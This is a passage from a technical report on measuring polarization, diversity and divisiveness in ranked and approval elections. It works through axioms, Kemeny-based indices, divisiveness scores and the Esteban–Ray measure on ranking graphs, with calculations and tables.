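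A later set of axioms shows why this happens. *Generalized Measures of Polarization in Preferences* (Can, Ozkes and Storcken, 2017) allows different weights for different pairs and needs only two axioms, regularity and additivity. Additivity applies when two groups of voters have no conflicting majorities, meaning there is no pair x and y for which most of one group prefer x and most of the other prefer y. The polarization of the combined population must then be the average of the two groups' scores, weighted by size.

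With three candidates, an evenly spread population consists of three pairs of opposed camps:

- a b c against c b a
- a c b against b c a
- b a c against c a b

Regularity gives each of these populations a polarization of 1. None has a majority on any question, so their majorities cannot conflict, and by additivity the combined population must also score 1. Anyone who thinks an even spread is less polarized than two camps therefore has to reject additivity, since regularity only sets the scores for consensus and for two camps. Additivity is hard to defend here because combining divisions that cut across each other can leave a population without clear camps.

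### Measuring diversity instead

Hashemi and Endriss propose three kinds of diversity index in *Measuring Diversity of Preferences in a Group*. The first counts the different views voters hold, for example as the number of distinct rankings minus 1. The second combines the distances between pairs of voters, and the third combines the voters' distances from a compromise, such as the majority view on each pair of candidates.

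The table shows four of these indices for the six-voter test cases, using averages where Hashemi and Endriss use sums. Footrule distance is the total number of places that candidates move between two rankings. In the last row, a tied pair counts as half a disagreement with the majority view.

| Index | Consensus | Two camps | Evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct rankings minus 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
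| Average swap distance between voters | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Average footrule distance between voters | 0 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Average distance from the majority view | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last index is the agreement index in another form. Doubling it and dividing by the number of pairs gives 1 − A.

Average swap distance looks more promising, because it compares whole rankings. It fails because of a simple identity. A ranking S and its reverse disagree about every pair of candidates, so any other ranking R disagrees with exactly one of them on each pair. With m candidates,

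distance from R to S + distance from R to the reverse of S = m(m − 1)/2

which is the maximum swap distance. The ranking b a c, for example, is 1 away from a b c and 2 away from c b a.

In both test cases, every ranking is as common as its reverse, so the voters' average distance from any ranking, including their own rankings, is half the maximum. With three candidates, the average distance between voters is therefore 1.5, or 1.8 if we leave out each voter's zero distance from themselves. This average is the same in both cases, but the individual distances are very different. When voters form two opposed camps, any two are 0 or 3 apart, while many pairs in the evenly spread population are 1 or 2 apart. In the later *Do we agree?*, Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz (2016) argue that a measure loses important information when it aggregates distances between pairs of preferences, and that it should consider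 the profile as a whole.

Footrule distance does not satisfy the identity. The distances from a b c to itself and to c b a add up to 4, but those from b a c to the same two rankings add up to 6. Footrule distance can therefore distinguish the test cases, as can the number of distinct rankings. But both score the even spread higher, which suits a diversity index and not a polarization index.

### Axioms and experiments for diversity

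Hashemi and Endriss do not settle on one meaning of diversity, but their axioms help to show the assumptions behind each index. Under **support invariance**, diversity depends only on which rankings occur, not on how many voters hold them. Under **monotonicity** (a different property from the one of that name above), diversity cannot rise when one voter adopts another's ranking.

Counting distinct rankings satisfies both axioms, but adding up the swap distances between all pairs of voters satisfies neither. If five voters rank a b c and one ranks c b a, the distances add up to 15. If two of the five switch to c b a, the total rises to 27. An index that satisfies either axiom must give both populations the same diversity score, even though the first is nearly unanimous and the second is evenly split.

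Hashemi and Endriss also prove that an index orders profiles by their number of distinct rankings exactly when it satisfies support invariance and two further conditions. The index must rate any profile with disagreement as more diverse than a unanimous one, and adding the same ranking to two profiles that both lack it must not change which is more diverse. They suggest reading this almost as an impossibility result, because counting distinct rankings performed poorly in their experiments.

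The experiments used a million profiles of 50 voters and five candidates from each of two sources. In one source, every ranking was equally likely. The other consisted of rankings of university courses by 153 students in Kraków. An index should show less diversity among the students than among the random voters, since real preferences have more structure. All four indices plotted did so, but the number of distinct rankings showed the difference least clearly. It also took only 22 different values in the random profiles, compared with 660 for the sum of swap distances.

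Voting rules had more problems on the random profiles with a higher sum of swap distances. Majorities were more often circular (a beats b, b beats c and c beats a), and common voting rules disagreed more often about the winner. Voters were also less satisfied with the winner under the Borda rule, which gives candidates points for each rival ranked below them.

These results support using the index as a warning sign in elections that resemble random ones, but not in elections split into opposed camps. If 26 voters have one ranking and 24 have its reverse, the sum of swap distances is 99.8% of its maximum, yet there are no circular majorities, and the larger camp's favourite beats every other candidate. Profiles like this practically never occur when voters choose rankings at random.

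The indices can also disagree about which of two profiles is more diverse. In the slides *Measuring Diversity of Preferences*, Hashemi and Endriss (2015) compare two camps of three voters with three pairs of voters, who rank a b c, b c a and c a b respectively. The three pairs have more distinct rankings but a lower average swap distance, 1.6 against 1.8. Their agreement index is 1/3 because voters split 4–2 on every comparison of two candidates. However, these majorities form a cycle, so no ranking can satisfy all of them.

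### Disagreement is equally high in both cases

One could argue that the agreement index is right to give the two test cases the same score. If we pick two voters at random, with replacement, and ask them about a random pair of candidates, the chance that they disagree is 1/2 in both cases, the highest possible value. Faliszewski and colleagues, who call 1 − A "disagreement", consider both cases extreme but very different in kind.

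This is a good defence of the index as a measure of disagreement. The index is also useful for choosing a compromise, since the reversal identity means that no compromise ranking is closer to the voters in one case than in the other. But the defence does not justify calling 1 − A polarization. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz acknowledge that one could consider two camps more cohesive than an even spread, because each camp is fully united, or could expect them to produce more conflict. They recommend developing measures that account for agreement within groups and distances between them.

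Using another existing index would often make little difference. Faliszewski and colleagues report that most are generalizations of the agreement index, correlate strongly with it on their data, or can take only a few values. The next section covers the indices they designed to separate the two cases.

### Which candidates divide the voters?

Instead of giving a whole profile one number, Colley, Grandi and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation*, score each candidate by how differently groups of voters rank it. To find the divisiveness of c:

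1. Choose another candidate, say a, and separate the voters who prefer c to a from those who prefer a to c.
2. Calculate c's average score in each group. With three candidates, first place counts as 1, second as 1/2 and third as 0.
3. Take the difference between the two averages, or 0 if one group is empty.
4. Repeat with every other candidate in place of a, and average the differences.

In the first profile of 11 voters, the six who prefer c to a all put c first and the other five all put c last, so the difference between the two groups is 1. Comparing c with b splits the voters into the same two groups, so c's divisiveness is also 1, the maximum.

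| Profile | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First profile of 11 voters | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Second profile of 11 voters | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Consensus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two camps (a b c and c b a) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Evenly spread | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Divisiveness distinguishes the two profiles with identical pairwise majorities because it groups voters by their answer to one question and then compares the groups' answers to other questions, much as measures of issue alignment do. In the two-camp case, it also shows that b is not divisive, since everyone ranks b second.

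This version of the measure does not account for the size of the groups. Colley and colleagues give an example with ten voters and six issues, in which nine voters put b first and the tenth puts b last, which is enough to give b a divisiveness of 1. Multiplying each difference by 4x(1 − x), where x is the share of voters on one side of the comparison, gives more weight to even splits and lowers b's score to 0.36. Another issue, which half the voters put second and half put fifth, then scores higher, at 0.41. The unweighted version is useful for finding minority objections, and the weighted one for finding issues that split the population into large groups.

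Colley and colleagues leave comparisons between whole populations to future work. Averaging the candidates' divisiveness scores would not separate two opposed camps from an even spread when there are three candidates, because both average 0.67. With four candidates, two camps average 0.67 and an even spread 0.56. (Colley and colleagues give 1/(m − 1) for an even spread with m candidates, but their definition yields (m + 1)/(3(m − 1)).) The result also depends on how we score candidates within each group. If we use the share of rivals that a candidate beats by majority, every candidate in the even spread has a divisiveness of 1, so the even spread averages higher than two camps.

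The measure comes from earlier work by Carlos Navarrete and co-authors on online participation. According to Colley and colleagues, Navarrete's team used crowdsourced political preferences to identify the most divisive proposals in government programmes. Such data are often incomplete, because few people will rank a long list of proposals. In simulations with 100 voters and more than about ten issues, randomly deleting 10% to 20% of the pairwise comparisons changed the order of the issues so much that its rank correlation with the original order fell below 0.5.

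On online platforms, an attacker can make an issue look divisive by adding fake voters who alternately rank it first and last. In simulations with eight issues and 100 voters with random rankings, adding about 35% more voters this way turned the least divisive issue into the most divisive. A platform might notice an attack this large, but Colley and colleagues point out that a better strategy might need fewer fake voters.

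## How do Kemeny-based indices separate polarization from diversity?

The agreement index gives two opposed camps and an even spread the same score because it depends only on pairwise majorities. In 2023, Faliszewski and colleagues proposed two indices that use whole rankings instead. They are based on how well a single ranking can represent all the voters, and how much better two, three or more rankings would do.

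The **k-Kemeny distance** is the smallest total swap distance from the voters to the nearest of k rankings, which we can choose freely. For the running example of 11 voters, the best single ranking is c b a, and the best pair is c b a and b a c:

| Number of voters | Ranking | Distance to c b a | Distance to the nearer of c b a and b a c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a b c | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | b a c | 2 | 0 |
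| 2 | c a b | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | c b a | 0 | 0 |
| Total for 11 voters | | 14 | 4 |

A large drop from one ranking to two is typical of an electorate with two camps, so the polarization index is

polarization = 2 × (1-Kemeny distance − 2-Kemeny distance) / (number of voters × number of candidate pairs)

Its value here is 2 × (14 − 4) / (11 × 3) = 20/33, or about 0.61. The factor of 2 makes the maximum 1 because, by the reversal identity, the better of two opposite rankings disagrees with the voters on at most half of the pairs, on average.

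When majorities are not circular, the best single ranking follows the majority on every pair, and the first half of the formula equals one minus the agreement index. In the example, this half is 28/33. If each of the two camps has its own ranking, 8/33 of disagreement remains inside the camps. Polarization is the difference, 20/33, which is the part of the disagreement that disappears when the voters are split into two groups.

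The diversity index uses the distances for every k:

diversity = (1-Kemeny distance + 2-Kemeny distance / 2 + 3-Kemeny distance / 3 + …) / (number of voters × number of candidate pairs)

In a diverse electorate, voters remain far from the nearest ranking even when there are many rankings to choose from. The 11 voters have a 3-Kemeny distance of 2 and a 4-Kemeny distance of 0, so their diversity is (14 + 2 + 0.67) / 33, or 0.51.

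| Profile with three candidates | Agreement | Polarization | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two camps | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Evenly spread | 0 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| First profile of 11 voters | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Second profile of 11 voters | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

The last two profiles have identical majorities but different values on the new indices. The first, with its two blocs, is more polarized, and the second, in which voters use all six rankings, is more diverse.

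Unlike the bimodality coefficient, the polarization index depends on both the size of the camps and the distance between them. If voters hold only two rankings, the index equals twice the smaller camp's share times the distance between the rankings, with that distance expressed as a fraction of the maximum. A 90–10 split between opposite rankings scores 0.2, and so does an equal split between rankings that differ on a fifth of the pairs. The index also rises when the rankings in each camp move closer to that camp's best ranking while the 1-Kemeny distance stays the same.

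*On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences* suggests using an index of this kind to find the candidates that divide voters. We move one candidate to the top of every ballot, which removes any disagreement about it, and recalculate the index. In the first profile, moving c lowers polarization from 0.61 to 0.24, while moving a or b lowers it to 0.30. This makes c the most divisive candidate, as in the previous section.

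### Why is an even spread not at zero?

A polarization of 0.56 for an even spread seems too high, and it is higher than the score of the second profile of 11 voters. The reason is that every ranking in an even spread has its reverse. If we choose two opposite rankings, a voter at distance d from one is at distance M − d from the other, where M is the number of candidate pairs. With a single ranking, the average distance is M/2. With two, each voter counts only the smaller of d and M − d, which saves the difference between d and M/2. So

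polarization of an even spread = 2 × (average difference between d and M/2) / M

With three candidates, the six values of d are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and M/2 is 1.5. The values differ from M/2 by 5/6 on average, and dividing this by M/2 gives 0.56.

With more candidates, most rankings are almost equally far from any ranking and its reverse, so measuring each ranking's distance to the nearer of the two, instead of to just one, reduces the total less. Faliszewski and colleagues report a polarization of 0.232 for an even spread over 8 candidates, 0.13 for 20, 0.054 for 100 and 0.024 for 500. The formula above reproduces all four figures. The score falls slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of candidates.

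A score of 0.4 is therefore below what an even spread would produce with three candidates, but about three times what it would produce with twenty. Anyone comparing elections with different numbers of candidates should report the even-spread value for each number alongside the scores.

The diversity index has a more serious scaling problem, because it has no fixed maximum. Two camps always score 1/2, but the score of an even spread grows slightly faster than the number of candidates, because the sum of the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on keeps growing with the number of different rankings. An electorate with far fewer voters than possible rankings also can't come close to the score of a true even spread. Faliszewski and colleagues considered dividing by the highest possible score, but found it hard to do and thought the index would still depend on the number of voters.

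### Finding the best rankings

Checking every possible set of rankings quickly becomes impractical. The 40,320 rankings of eight candidates form about 813 million pairs, and twenty candidates have more than two quintillion rankings. A fast method that works in every case is unlikely to exist, because the problem is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that such a method would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none are known. The problem is NP-hard even for a single ranking and four voters.

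Faliszewski and colleagues get around this by considering only rankings that some voter submitted. This at most doubles the distance when the best freely chosen ranking for a group of voters is replaced with the submitted ballot nearest to it. That ballot is at least as close to the original ranking as any ballot in the group, so by the triangle inequality, each voter's distance to it is at most twice their distance to the original ranking.

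The bound is nearly tight. Suppose seven voters start from the same ranking of eight candidates, and each swaps a different pair of adjacent candidates. The original ranking is at distance 1 from each ballot, for a total of 7, while any one of the ballots is at distance 2 from each of the other six, for a total of 12.

The restricted problem resembles the well-studied problem of placing k warehouses to minimize the total distance to customers. Here the ballots are both the customers and the possible sites. The restricted problem is still NP-hard, but the best algorithms for placing warehouses guarantee a total distance within 2.7 times the minimum. Doubling this factor gives a guarantee of 5.4 times the minimum for the k-Kemeny distance.

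These algorithms are difficult to implement, so Faliszewski and colleagues used a simpler local search. It starts with k ballots and replaces one at a time as long as this reduces the total distance. Its guarantee is weaker, a factor of 10, but local search did much better than a greedy method that adds the most useful ballot at each step. The greedy method can fail badly on the profiles that matter most for polarization. If there are two large opposed camps and a few scattered voters, it first picks a ballot in the middle and then one from a camp, leaving the other camp far from both. In the worst case, the greedy method's total was 482 swaps higher than local search's.

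A good approximation guarantee for each distance does not ensure an accurate polarization score, because the index depends on the difference between two distances. Suppose three voters rank b a c d, a c b d and a b d c, each one adjacent swap away from a b c d. Their 1-Kemeny distance is 3 and their 2-Kemeny distance is 2, so polarization is 0.11. If we allow only submitted ballots as central rankings, the first distance rises to 4 and the second stays at 2, which doubles polarization to 0.22.

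### What did the maps show?

To test the indices, Faliszewski and colleagues generated 292 elections, each with 8 candidates and 96 voters. Most came from standard random models, and 24 were samples of real votes, including ballots from a 2002 Irish election and responses to a sushi survey. They measured the distance between two elections by matching their candidates and voters so that the total swap distance between matched votes was as small as possible. They used these distances to draw a map in which similar elections are close together.

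Each index was strongly related to the distance from its own test case. The more agreement an election had, the closer it was to consensus. The same was true of diversity and the even spread, and of polarization and the two-camp case. All three correlations were stronger than −0.9. (The even spread was an approximation with 96 voters.)

A second map uses only the agreement and diversity scores as coordinates. After being stretched and tilted into a triangle with the three test cases at the corners, it looks very similar to the first map, and even most of the outliers are in similar places. Agreement and diversity therefore contain most of the information in the map, and polarization can largely be predicted from them.

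The positions of the random models also made sense:

- In the Mallows model, voters start from a common ranking and depart from it at random. As the departures grew, elections moved from consensus towards the even spread.
- In the urn model, each ballot makes identical ballots more likely later on. When this effect was strong, a few large blocs formed and elections lay between consensus and two camps.
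- In single-peaked elections, candidates have positions on a line, and the top few candidates on any ballot are always next to each other on that line. There are two common ways to generate such ballots, and one of them produced more polarized elections than the other.

The more polarizing method, named after the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, makes each candidate equally likely to be a voter's favourite. A voter whose favourite is at one end of the line has to rank the others in order along it, so with eight candidates, a quarter of the voters have one of two exactly opposite rankings. The other method, named after Toby Walsh, makes every permitted ranking equally likely, so only about 1.5% of voters have one of those two.

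The correlations provide less independent evidence than they may seem to, because the indices and the map both use swap distance. The designers also built the indices to separate the same three test cases, and 22 of the elections were direct mixtures of two of them. The experiment shows that the indices change smoothly between the test cases, which was not obvious in advance, but it doesn't show whether people would find the high-scoring elections polarized. Nobody seems to have asked experts to rate ranked elections, as Koudenburg and colleagues did with histograms. *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences* includes the 2023 indices in a literature it calls "still not at all conclusive".

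### Comparing elections of different sizes

All the elections on the 2023 map had the same numbers of voters and candidates and complete ballots. Real elections vary in size, and many voters rank only their favourites. Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026), in *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes*, revised the indices to deal with both problems. They restrict the rankings to submitted ballots by definition, not just to save time, and replace the diversity index with a simple average over one to five rankings:

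diversity = 2/5 × (sum of the k-Kemeny distances for k = 1 to 5) / (number of voters × number of candidate pairs)

This version runs from 0 to 1. Two camps score 1/5, because only the first of the five distances is above zero. An even spread approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows, because five rankings are then close to very few of the possible rankings. Its score is much lower with few candidates, at 0.42 for three. Stopping at five is a practical choice, which Faliszewski and colleagues admit may look ad hoc. They report that this version captured the same notion as the original index in their initial experiments.

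Because agreement, diversity and polarization are all on the same scale, an election's three scores can serve as coordinates for measuring the distance between elections of any size. A map made this way covers a large part of Preflib, a public collection of real-world rankings, with up to about 2,600 candidates and 64,000 voters. Hardly any of the elections were near the two-camp case. Those that stood out slightly included votes for the presidency of the American Psychological Association, where there is some tension between academics and clinicians, and Netflix users' rankings of three or four films.

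As shown above, having few candidates raises measured polarization on its own. An even spread scores 0.56 with three films and at least 0.39 with four, so the Netflix users may not have been divided into camps. Incomplete ballots lower measured polarization, because the revised measures treat unranked candidates as tied. Two voters who leave out the same candidates count as agreeing about them, so heavily truncated elections may look closer to consensus than they are. The map is good evidence that exact two-camp elections are rare in this collection, but weaker evidence about how polarized the voters were.

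### Diversity without weights

The two versions of the diversity index weight the k-Kemeny distances differently, and neither choice of weights has a strong justification. Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores*, avoid weights by comparing the whole list of distances per voter. They call one election more diverse than another if none of its distances is smaller than the other's. By this test, the second profile of 11 voters is more diverse than the first, because its total distances for one, two and three rankings are 14, 7 and 4, compared with 14, 4 and 2.

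The test is sometimes inconclusive, as with the two profiles that Hashemi and Endriss compared. The distances are 9, 0 and 0 for the two opposed camps and 8, 4 and 0 for the three pairs of voters (a b c, b c a and c a b), so the first distance is larger for the camps and the second is larger for the pairs. Both diversity indices are higher for the three pairs, but an index that put nearly all its weight on the first distance would be higher for the two camps.

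In the same example, the three pairs form three perfectly united camps but score 0.44 on the polarization index, less than an even spread, because the index stops at two groups. The camps are visible in the full list of distances, where the distance falls to zero at three rankings. A researcher can therefore detect fragmentation by looking for the number of rankings at which the distance drops sharply, although no version of the index does this automatically.

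Faliszewski and colleagues used the lists to compare *structured domains*, which are sets of rankings that follow a pattern, such as the single-peaked rankings. They treated each domain as an election with one voter per permitted ranking, usually with eight candidates. The "caterpillar" domain was the most diverse. To build one of its rankings, we take the candidates in a fixed order and put each in the highest or lowest place still free.

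With candidates a, b and c, the two domains are:

| Domain | Permitted rankings | Distances for one, two and three rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar | a b c, a c b, b c a, c b a | 6, 2, 1 |
| Single-peaked | a b c, b a c, b c a, c b a | 4, 2, 1 |

Both domains contain four rankings, but the caterpillar domain contains the reverse of each of its rankings, so no compromise can be close to everyone. With eight candidates, both have 128 rankings, and the caterpillar domain is again more diverse. It is also more diverse than a much larger domain in which voters and candidates are points in three-dimensional space and voters prefer the candidates closest to them. The number of permitted rankings is therefore a poor guide to diversity by this standard.

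Conitzer's method of generating single-peaked ballots gives a higher 1-Kemeny distance than Walsh's, but lower distances for two or more rankings. Conitzer elections are therefore more polarized, while Walsh elections are more diverse if we disregard the 1-Kemeny distance.

Structured domains make some of the calculations easier, but not always the one needed for polarization. In single-peaked and caterpillar elections, finding the best single ranking is easy because majorities are never circular, but finding the best two is still NP-hard. In single-crossing elections, the voters can be lined up so that, for any two candidates, everyone who prefers one stands to the same side of everyone who prefers the other. Swap distances then add up along the line, as distances do on an opinion scale, and a fast algorithm finds the best k rankings for any k.

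The same research group has since proposed an alternative that needs neither weights nor a number of clusters. Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains*, measure how well a domain covers the set of all possible rankings:

outer diversity = 1 − 2 × (average distance from a random ranking to the nearest permitted one) / (number of candidate pairs)

Outer diversity is 0 for a single ranking and 1 for the set of all rankings. It orders the domains much as the k-Kemeny lists do, with the caterpillar domain again scoring highest. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (2026) finds strong evidence that no other domain without circular majorities scores higher, and only a weak correlation between a domain's size and its outer diversity. But the measure depends only on which rankings are permitted, not on how many voters hold them. In this form it can't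 distinguish an even split between a b c and c b a from a 99–1 split, so it is better suited to domains than to electorates.

### Approval ballots

In many elections, voters approve as many candidates as they like instead of ranking them. Faliszewski and colleagues (2026) look for indices of agreement, diversity and polarization that work for these approval elections. The main difficulty is that elections differ in how many candidates a typical voter approves.

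The obvious agreement index takes the gap between the shares of voters who approve and disapprove of each candidate, and averages it over the candidates. If voters approve each candidate at random with probability 1/2, each candidate gets about half the votes and the index is close to 0, as it should be (0.10 in simulations with 60 voters and 60 candidates). If the probability is 1/4, about three quarters of the voters disapprove of each candidate. The index then rises to 0.49, about halfway to full agreement, even though the voters still choose at random. It reaches 0.97 when 60 voters each approve a different single candidate.

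One of their solutions is to average the correlation between pairs of ballots, counting approval as 1 and disapproval as 0. The correlation is 1 for identical ballots and −1 for opposite ones. It is around 0 for independent random ballots, whatever the probability of approval, and both sets of random voters now have an agreement of 0.02.

Any agreement index can then be turned into a polarization index. We split the voters into two groups so that agreement within the groups is as high as possible, and subtract the agreement in the whole electorate:

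polarization = average agreement within the two groups, weighted by size − overall agreement

The 2023 index for rankings is a special case in which agreement is 1 minus twice the 1-Kemeny distance per voter and candidate pair. For the 11 voters, this agreement is 5/33 overall and 25/33 within the two groups, so the difference is again 20/33.

Faliszewski and colleagues apply the recipe to two agreement indices. One is the average correlation. The other is based on the distance from the voters to a central ballot that follows the majority on each candidate. The distance between two ballots is the number of candidates on which they differ. A third polarization index, which doesn't involve groups, is the standard deviation of the distances between all pairs of voters, multiplied by 2 and divided by the number of candidates. This is the square root of the variance of distances that Flache and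 Macy used, rescaled so that two equal, opposite camps score 1.

The table shows the scores for elections with 60 voters and 60 candidates. In a party election, each party's supporters approve all of its candidates and no others.

| Election | Central ballot | Correlation | Standard deviation of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal parties | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two parties, one twice as large | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
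| Three equal parties | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Voter 1 approves the first candidate, voter 2 the first two, and so on | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Random ballots, approving half | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

All three indices score two equal parties highest and three parties well above random ballots, but they differ in how high they score three parties. Splitting the voters into two groups leaves two of the parties together in a mixed group. On the central-ballot index, the mixed group has no agreement, so only the other group, a third of the voters, contributes. On the correlation index, the mixed group has an agreement of 1/4, so the total is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2. The standard deviation does not require splitting the voters. Two random voters are from the same party a third of the time and otherwise disagree about two thirds of the candidates, which gives 0.63.

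The score of 0.18 for random ballots is partly an artefact, because the index also compares each voter with themselves, which gives a distance of zero. Without these comparisons, the score would be about 0.13. The score also falls as the number of candidates grows, as does the polarization of an even spread of rankings.

The scores differ most in the fourth row of the table, where all the voters rank the candidates in the same order and differ only in how many they approve. The standard deviation is high because the voter who approves one candidate and the voter who approves all 60 have almost opposite ballots. Faliszewski and colleagues consider both high and low scores defensible. But if polarization requires two groups, the low scores are more convincing, because these voters are spread evenly from one extreme to the other.

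The maps use the correlation-based indices of agreement, diversity and polarization because the sum of these three was closest to constant across elections. A nearly constant sum makes the indices a compact summary, but it does not show that each measures what its name suggests. Most of the real elections had very low polarization and more diversity than agreement. Surveys from French presidential elections were relatively polarized, while votes on city budgets were mostly diverse, possibly because many cities let residents approve only a few projects.

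## Can the Esteban–Ray measure be applied to rankings?

The Esteban–Ray formula uses positions only to calculate distances, so we can apply it to rankings by using swap distance. It is less clear whether the reasons for using the formula still hold for rankings, because Esteban and Ray derived it from moves along a line.

Huremović and Ozkes, whose paper appeared in the *Journal of Mathematical Economics* in 2022, replace the line with a graph of positions. People stand at the points of the graph, links can have any length, and the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path. If nᵢ people stand at point i, then

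P = K Σᵢ Σⱼ nᵢ² nⱼ d(i, j)

This is the Esteban–Ray formula with α = 1. One of their examples is the graph of rankings, where a link of length 1 joins any two rankings that are one swap apart. For three candidates, this is the hexagon from the first section.

The graph has to include rankings that nobody submitted. Huremović and Ozkes point out that empty positions add nothing to the sum but can lie on the shortest path between occupied ones. In the running example of 11 voters, nobody ranks a c b or b c a. Without those two corners, the hexagon would split into two pieces, and the distance between the blocs would be undefined.

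### Scoring the 11 voters

Huremović and Ozkes draw this profile but do not score it. The scores for rankings below, and the results that concern only rankings, are this report's own calculations. With K = 1, the pairs of groups contribute the following amounts (product of sizes × sum of sizes × distance):

| Groups | Sizes | Distance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b c and b a c | 2 and 3 | 1 | 30 |
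| a b c and c a b | 2 and 2 | 2 | 32 |
| a b c and c b a | 2 and 4 | 3 | 144 |
| b a c and c a b | 3 and 2 | 3 | 90 |
| b a c and c b a | 3 and 4 | 2 | 168 |
| c a b and c b a | 2 and 4 | 1 | 48 |
| Total | | | 512 |

To compare different graphs, Huremović and Ozkes suggest dividing each score by the highest possible score. Here the highest is 5.5 × 5.5 × 11 × 3 = 998.25, for two groups of 5.5 voters with opposite rankings. The profile's normalized score is therefore 512/998.25, or about 0.51. The second profile of 11 voters, which has the same pairwise majorities but uses all six rankings, scores 358/998.25, or about 0.36.

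The table shows what identification contributes. Every score is a share of the two-camp score for the same α.

| Profile with three candidates | α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0 | 0 |
| Two camps | 1 | 1 |
| Evenly spread | 1 | 0.33 |
| Three equal camps (a b c, b c a and c a b) | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| First profile of 11 voters | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Second profile of 11 voters | 0.97 | 0.36 |

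When α is 0, the measure is the average swap distance, which depends only on pairwise majorities and so can't distinguish between the two profiles or between the two test cases. When α is 1, it distinguishes both pairs. It also gives three united camps a higher value than an even spread, while the Kemeny-based polarization index does the reverse.

The same happens with any number of candidates, m. In both the two-camp and the evenly spread case, every voter's average distance from the others is half the maximum, so alienation is equal. But each voter shares a ranking with half the population in the first case and with only 1/m! of it in the second. Dividing one identification by the other gives

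evenly spread score / two-camp score = (2/m!)^α

With α = 1, this is 1/3 for three candidates, 1/12 for four and 1/20,160 for eight.

### Which α do the axioms allow?

Huremović and Ozkes keep Esteban and Ray's axioms as far as a graph permits. The first two need only small changes. When two small groups merge, the merged group must be as far from the large group as the two were on average. When the middle group moves slightly further from the larger end group, it must get closer to the smaller end group by the same amount. On a graph, unlike on a line, this can move it a long way from its old position.

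Axiom 3, about emptying the middle, changes more. On a line, the two end groups are always twice as far from each other as from a group halfway between them, but on a graph, three groups can be almost equally far apart. Huremović and Ozkes require polarization to rise when the middle empties if the end groups are further from each other than from the middle group, however small the difference.

Suppose the middle group is 1 away from each end group, and the end groups are 1.01 apart. Of six people, four start in the middle and move to the ends in two steps:

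| People in the middle and at each end | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 | 26.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 34.1 | 48.2 | 68.1 |
| 0, 3, 3 | 31.5 | 54.5 | 94.5 |

With α = 0.5, the second step lowers the score because three equal groups score higher than two. With α = 1.5, the first step lowers it because breaking up the group of four loses too much identification. Both values satisfy the axiom on a line, but here only α = 1 raises the score at both steps. Huremović and Ozkes prove that it is the only value that satisfies the axioms on every graph.

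They conclude that it may be wrong to use values of α other than 1 in studies of ethnic or linguistic groups, which can rarely be placed along a line. Esteban and Ray had already arrived at α = 1 in two other ways, through a model of conflict in 1999 and an additional axiom in 2011.

A weaker version of Axiom 3 requires polarization to rise only if the end groups are at least c times as far from each other as from the middle group. A larger c allows a wider range of α, and setting c to 2 restores the original range, up to about 1.6.

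For rankings, the range depends on the number of candidates:

- **Three candidates:** if the end groups are further from each other than from the middle, they are always exactly twice as far. The hexagon therefore behaves like a line, and Axiom 3 allows every α up to about 1.6.
- **Four candidates:** the smallest ratio is 4/3. The ranking a b c d, for example, is 3 swaps from both d a b c and b c d a, which are 4 swaps from each other. This leaves a range of roughly 0.4 to 1.4.
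- **More candidates:** the ratio can get as close to 1 as we like, so only α = 1 works for elections of every size.

The argument for α = 1 therefore also applies to rankings, provided that we want a single formula for any number of candidates. The argument for making alienation proportional to distance does not apply, because it depends on the first two axioms, which concern groups that are arbitrarily close together and moves that are arbitrarily small. Different rankings are always at least one swap apart, so these axioms do not rule anything out on ranking graphs.

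Squared swap distance would then be equally acceptable, which is similar to what Crespo and Raventós-Pujol found for indivisible people on a line. With α = 1, it gives the two profiles of 11 voters scores of 0.39 and 0.25, so their order doesn't change. Proportional alienation is still the natural choice for anyone who wants rankings and all other graphs to follow the same rule.

### Do two opposed camps always score highest?

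Many points on a graph can be at the greatest possible distance from each other, so it isn't obvious that two groups should score higher than three or four. Huremović and Ozkes prove that they do when α = 1. The argument turns any population into two equal groups without ever lowering its score:

1. Stretch every distance between occupied points to the greatest distance in the graph.
2. Merge the two smallest groups. If they have a and b members and everyone else numbers S, the score changes by ab(2S − a − b) times the distance. With four or more groups, S includes at least two that are no smaller than these, so the score rises. Repeat until three groups remain.
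3. Reduce the three groups to two.
4. Make the two groups equal, which maximizes the product of their sizes.

For step 3, the 2020 working paper uses Axiom 3, which covers only cases where two of the groups are the same size. The formula in step 2 covers the other cases. With three groups, S is the largest, so 2S is at least a + b and merging the other two cannot lower the score.

Huremović and Ozkes add that no other α guarantees this result, but that claim is too strong, because every step of the argument also works for any α between 1 and 2. The claim does hold for α = 0.5, where the table above shows three groups of two scoring higher than two groups of three.

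The measure works better on rankings than on graphs in general. Two equal camps with opposite rankings reach the highest score for every α from 0 to 2, though other profiles tie with them when α is 0. Two randomly chosen voters disagree about any pair of candidates at most half the time, so the average distance is at most half the maximum. If no ranking has more than half the voters, nobody's identification exceeds (1/2)^α. Two equal, opposite camps reach both limits, so no such profile scores higher. A similar calculation covers profiles in which one ranking has a majority.

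### When no two ballots match

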